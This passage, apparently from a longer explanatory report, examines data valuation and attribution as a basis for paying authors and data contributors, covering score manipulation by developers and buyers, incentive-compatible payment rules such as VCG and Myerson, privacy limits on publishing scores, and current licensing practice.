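The same study found serious errors even without manipulation. Five contributors had labels that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% random. GTG-Shapley gave them 20.3%, 19.3%, 19.7%, 21.8% and 18.9% of the credit, so the contributor with useless labels would have earned almost as much as the one with perfect labels. A score based on cosine similarity put all five in the right order. But when the server switched to Krum, an aggregation rule that keeps only the update closest to the others, this score ranked the two noisiest contributors highest. Federations adopt rules like Krum to protect against bad participants, but doing so can make payments less accurate.

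### Developers who lower the bill

When a developer pays authors by attribution scores, both the developer and the authors have a motive to change the scores. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues at Dartmouth College, 2026) tested what a developer could do without breaking any rules. It assumed an independent attributor who holds authentic copies of all the texts, chooses the attribution method and examines the model that the public uses. The developer never sees a score and only decides how to continue training the model after the main run, which every developer does anyway.

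They trained a language model with 11 million weights on twenty popular books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Five books cost the developer nothing, and the authors of the other fifteen were due payment. They repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books. For each of 1,000 points in texts that the model generated, the attributor found the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores and split the payment equally among them. The developer then fine-tuned the model on the paid books, and in some versions also made it partly *unlearn* the free ones, which means training it to predict them worse. The results were:

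| Model | Accuracy on authors' text | Judge names the right book | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.68 | 0.67 | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.82 | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| Fine-tuned, mild unlearning | 0.58 | 0.79 | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| Fine-tuned, stronger unlearning | 0.48 | 0.82 | $0.26 | $0.60 |

The shares move because TRAK and LoGra scores depend on the size of gradients as well as their direction. Text the model has just been made to forget has larger gradients than text it predicts well, so the forgotten free books displace paid books from the top 1,000. Yu and colleagues found a similar bias against well-learned text when no one was manipulating the scores. The worst-hit author's share fell from $0.13 to $0.01 under TRAK, and from $0.11 to $0.06 under LoGra.

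Keating and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the developer gets more out of the authors' work while paying less for it. Accuracy on held-out text from the authors' books fell in every version, and by 20 points in the one with the largest royalty cut. Their evidence that the model kept the authors' style is that another language model, GPT-4o, could more often tell which book a generated passage sounded like, but a passage can resemble *Moby-Dick* and still be bad. No company would give up 20 points of accuracy to save on royalties, so the fine-tuned model without unlearning is the more realistic case. Its royalty cut was 9% under TRAK and 7% under LoGra. It lost accuracy too, which Keating and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

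The model is also tiny by commercial standards, and the experiment includes no retraining without the authors' books, so it can't show what share they should have received. Their losses did depend heavily on the attribution method. The same stronger unlearning cost authors 62.5% of their income under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra. The parties could prevent this manipulation by agreeing to score a copy of the model saved before any post-training, but the scores would then apply to a model that nobody uses.

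A buyer who runs the valuation may be able to lower the price of the data without changing the model. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) compared 12 ways of filling in missing entries in a dataset, a routine step before training. Leave-one-out values and two estimates of Shapley values were unstable across these methods, so a buyer could pick one that makes the data cheap. A seller would have difficulty proving that the choice was deliberate.

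### Why an accurate value can be a poor price

Even exact values that nobody has tampered with can make bad prices, because they measure what the data add for the buyer but not what supplying the data costs the seller. Only the seller knows that cost, which may include collecting and cleaning the data and the risk to patients' privacy. In *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, first titled *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*, Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) study a market in which sellers report their costs and a platform then decides how much data to take from each. They prove that sellers paid by leave-one-out value gain from misreporting their costs, and they point out that the Shapley value has the same problem.

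In an invented example, two hospitals sell scans to a platform, and a model trained on x scans from one and y from the other is worth x + y − (x² + y² + xy)/3000 dollars. Each scan costs either hospital $0.20 to supply. If both report that cost, the platform takes 800 scans from each, and the model is worth $960. With only one hospital, it would take 1,200 scans and get a model worth $720. Each hospital's leave-one-out payment is the difference, $240, which leaves a profit of $80 after $160 in costs.

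Now one hospital falsely claims that its scans cost $0.30. The platform takes 600 from it and 900 from the other, and the model is worth $930. The hospital's payment falls by $30, to $210, but its costs fall by $40, so its profit rises to $90. It gains because the other hospital's extra 100 scans keep the model's value up, and its own leave-one-out payment includes the value those scans add. The total gain, which is the model's value minus the real costs of both hospitals, drops from $640 to $630. Shapley payments have the same flaw, since the same false report raises the hospital's profit from $320 to about $326.

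Economists solved the general version of this problem decades ago, and Fan and colleagues adapt two of their solutions to data. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment* pays a seller the amount its presence adds to everybody else's gain. With honest reports, the model's value minus the other hospital's costs is $800. Without the seller it would be $480, so the payment is $320 and the seller's profit is $160. Claiming $0.30 lowers the payment to $270 and the profit to $150, so the seller earns more by reporting honestly. The *Myerson payment* covers the seller's reported cost and adds a bonus for the data that the platform would still have bought at each higher price. In this example it also comes to $320.

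Fan and colleagues prove that the Myerson payment is the smallest one that rewards honesty and never leaves a seller out of pocket. The buyer here still pays $640 for the two datasets, compared with $480 under leave-one-out. These payment rules remove the motive to lie about costs, but a seller can still gain by inflating the measured value of its data, so the rules also need a trustworthy figure for what the data are worth to the buyer.

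*A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* raises two more objections to using values as prices. A seller has to hand over its data before it learns the price, which weakens its bargaining position. Valuation methods are good at finding outliers, so they can also undervalue data from minority groups whose records look unusual. A hospital that serves such a group may have high costs and a low score, even though a buyer whose model will be used on those patients needs its data.

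### Rewarding honest data

Sim and colleagues address dishonesty about data rather than costs, for Bayesian models, which represent what they have learned as probabilities. They define utility as the gain in the log probability that the model gives to a hidden validation set, then pay each contributor its Shapley value or another semivalue.

Scoring by log probability penalizes a contributor for copying its own records, because the copies make the model overconfident. Suppose a hospital has seen ten patients, seven of whom had a disease, and the model initially treats every disease rate as equally likely. After training on those records, the model gives the next patient a 2/3 probability of having the disease. If the hospital submits its records three times, the model sees 21 cases out of 30 and the probability rises to 0.6875. By the hospital's own estimate of 2/3, copying lowers the expected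 log probability for that patient from −0.6365 to −0.6375. A loss of 0.001 would hardly deter a hospital that wasn't sure how the scoring worked. Scoring by accuracy wouldn't penalize the copying at all, because the model predicts the disease in both cases.

Sim and colleagues prove that submitting true data maximises a contributor's expected payment, provided that the other contributors are honest too. In tests with three sources, honesty earned more on average than withholding half the data, mislabelling it, copying it or adding noise. The guarantee depends on several further conditions:

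- The contributors agree on the model and its starting assumptions.
- Each contributor submits one dataset under one name.
- The validation set stays hidden and comes from the same process as the model assumes. When Sim and colleagues added enough noise to it, withholding or corrupting data could earn more than honesty.

A fixed budget also weakens the guarantee. If the organiser divided the money in proportion to the scores, each contributor's data would also change the scaling, so the organiser has to set the payment per unit of score in advance and cap the payments. In one test with a cap, a source that submitted its data three times earned as much as it would have by being honest. Without a validation set, the organiser can test each contributor on the others' data, but two equally useful contributors may then earn different amounts. The proof doesn't cover ordinary neural networks, which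 most hospitals and publishers would be training.

### What published scores give away

Contributors can check their payments more easily if everyone's scores are public, but scores can reveal private facts. A very large score may show that a particular patient's record was in the training data, or that it was unusual. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) examines whether this can be prevented by *differential privacy*, a guarantee that the published result would have been almost equally likely if any one record had been different. The usual method is to add random noise in proportion to the largest effect one record could have on the result.

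Valuation is meant to measure the effects that this noise hides. Fu and colleagues changed one label in a small set of handwritten digits and recalculated every record's Shapley value with five sampling methods. With the best method, the largest change in a score was about the size of an average score, and with three others it was almost five times that size. Noise large enough to hide one record would therefore obscure most of the scores.

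They also trained an image classifier with differential privacy and computed TracIn and quadratic In-Run Shapley scores from that run. For a given test image, only 39% to 52% of the 100 highest-scoring training images were also in the top 100 without the privacy noise. Much stronger privacy hardly lowered this overlap. Scores for individual records can also differ between two ordinary runs with different seeds, so the privacy noise may not explain the whole difference.

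These figures are for single records. A hospital's participation usually isn't secret, and one patient only slightly changes a total over thousands of records, so publishing ten hospital totals should need far less noise. Competitors could still see from the totals whose data are good. Keeping each score confidential helps less in small groups, because Shapley values add up to the model's total gain. With two contributors, each can work out the other's score by subtracting its own from the total.

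### Who pays by measured contribution

As of late 2026, payment by measured contribution is still mostly a proposal. Keating and colleagues list researchers, attribution companies and music collecting societies among those who want it. Sweden's STIM launched a licence for AI music in September 2025, and Canada's SOCAN announced a collaboration with the company Musical AI on attribution and pay in July 2026. These are steps towards such payments, but neither announcement shows that scores already decide what a songwriter earns. For federated learning, Pejo and colleagues cite MELLODDY, a project in which competing drug companies trained models together, as a case where reliable scores would matter, not as one where scores set payments.

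Rightsholders have instead relied on bargaining and lawsuits. In late 2025, Warner settled with the music generator Suno, and Universal and Warner each settled with Suno's competitor Udio. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book, for obtaining pirated copies of their books. The rate didn't depend on how much any book had improved a model.

Collective remuneration is a systematic form of this flat payment. Developers pay a fee into a common fund, and a collecting society divides it according to measures that don't depend on the model, such as the number of works, their sales or how often broadcasters play them. Many European countries already do something similar with a levy on copying devices and blank storage media. Nobody has to retrain a model or publish scores, and a developer can't shift the shares through post-training.

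But the rule ignores how useful the data are for training. A publisher with rare and useful texts earns no more per book than one whose texts duplicate other publishers', so the fund gives people little reason to collect data that models lack. Payment per work also rewards owners who split one work into several, much as group Shapley does, or who register large numbers of worthless works. Someone also has to set the size of the fee, which contributor scores wouldn't settle either.

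A fixed rule, such as an equal split or payment per book, can still beat a bad score. For contributors D to H, an equal split sent 20% of the money to the wrong people, compared with 27% for the low-compute scores, before anyone had a reason to cheat. In Keating and colleagues' experiment, payment per book would have given the fifteen paid books $0.75 of each dollar, close to their $0.72 under both attribution methods. Fine-tuning and unlearning would not have changed the $0.75.
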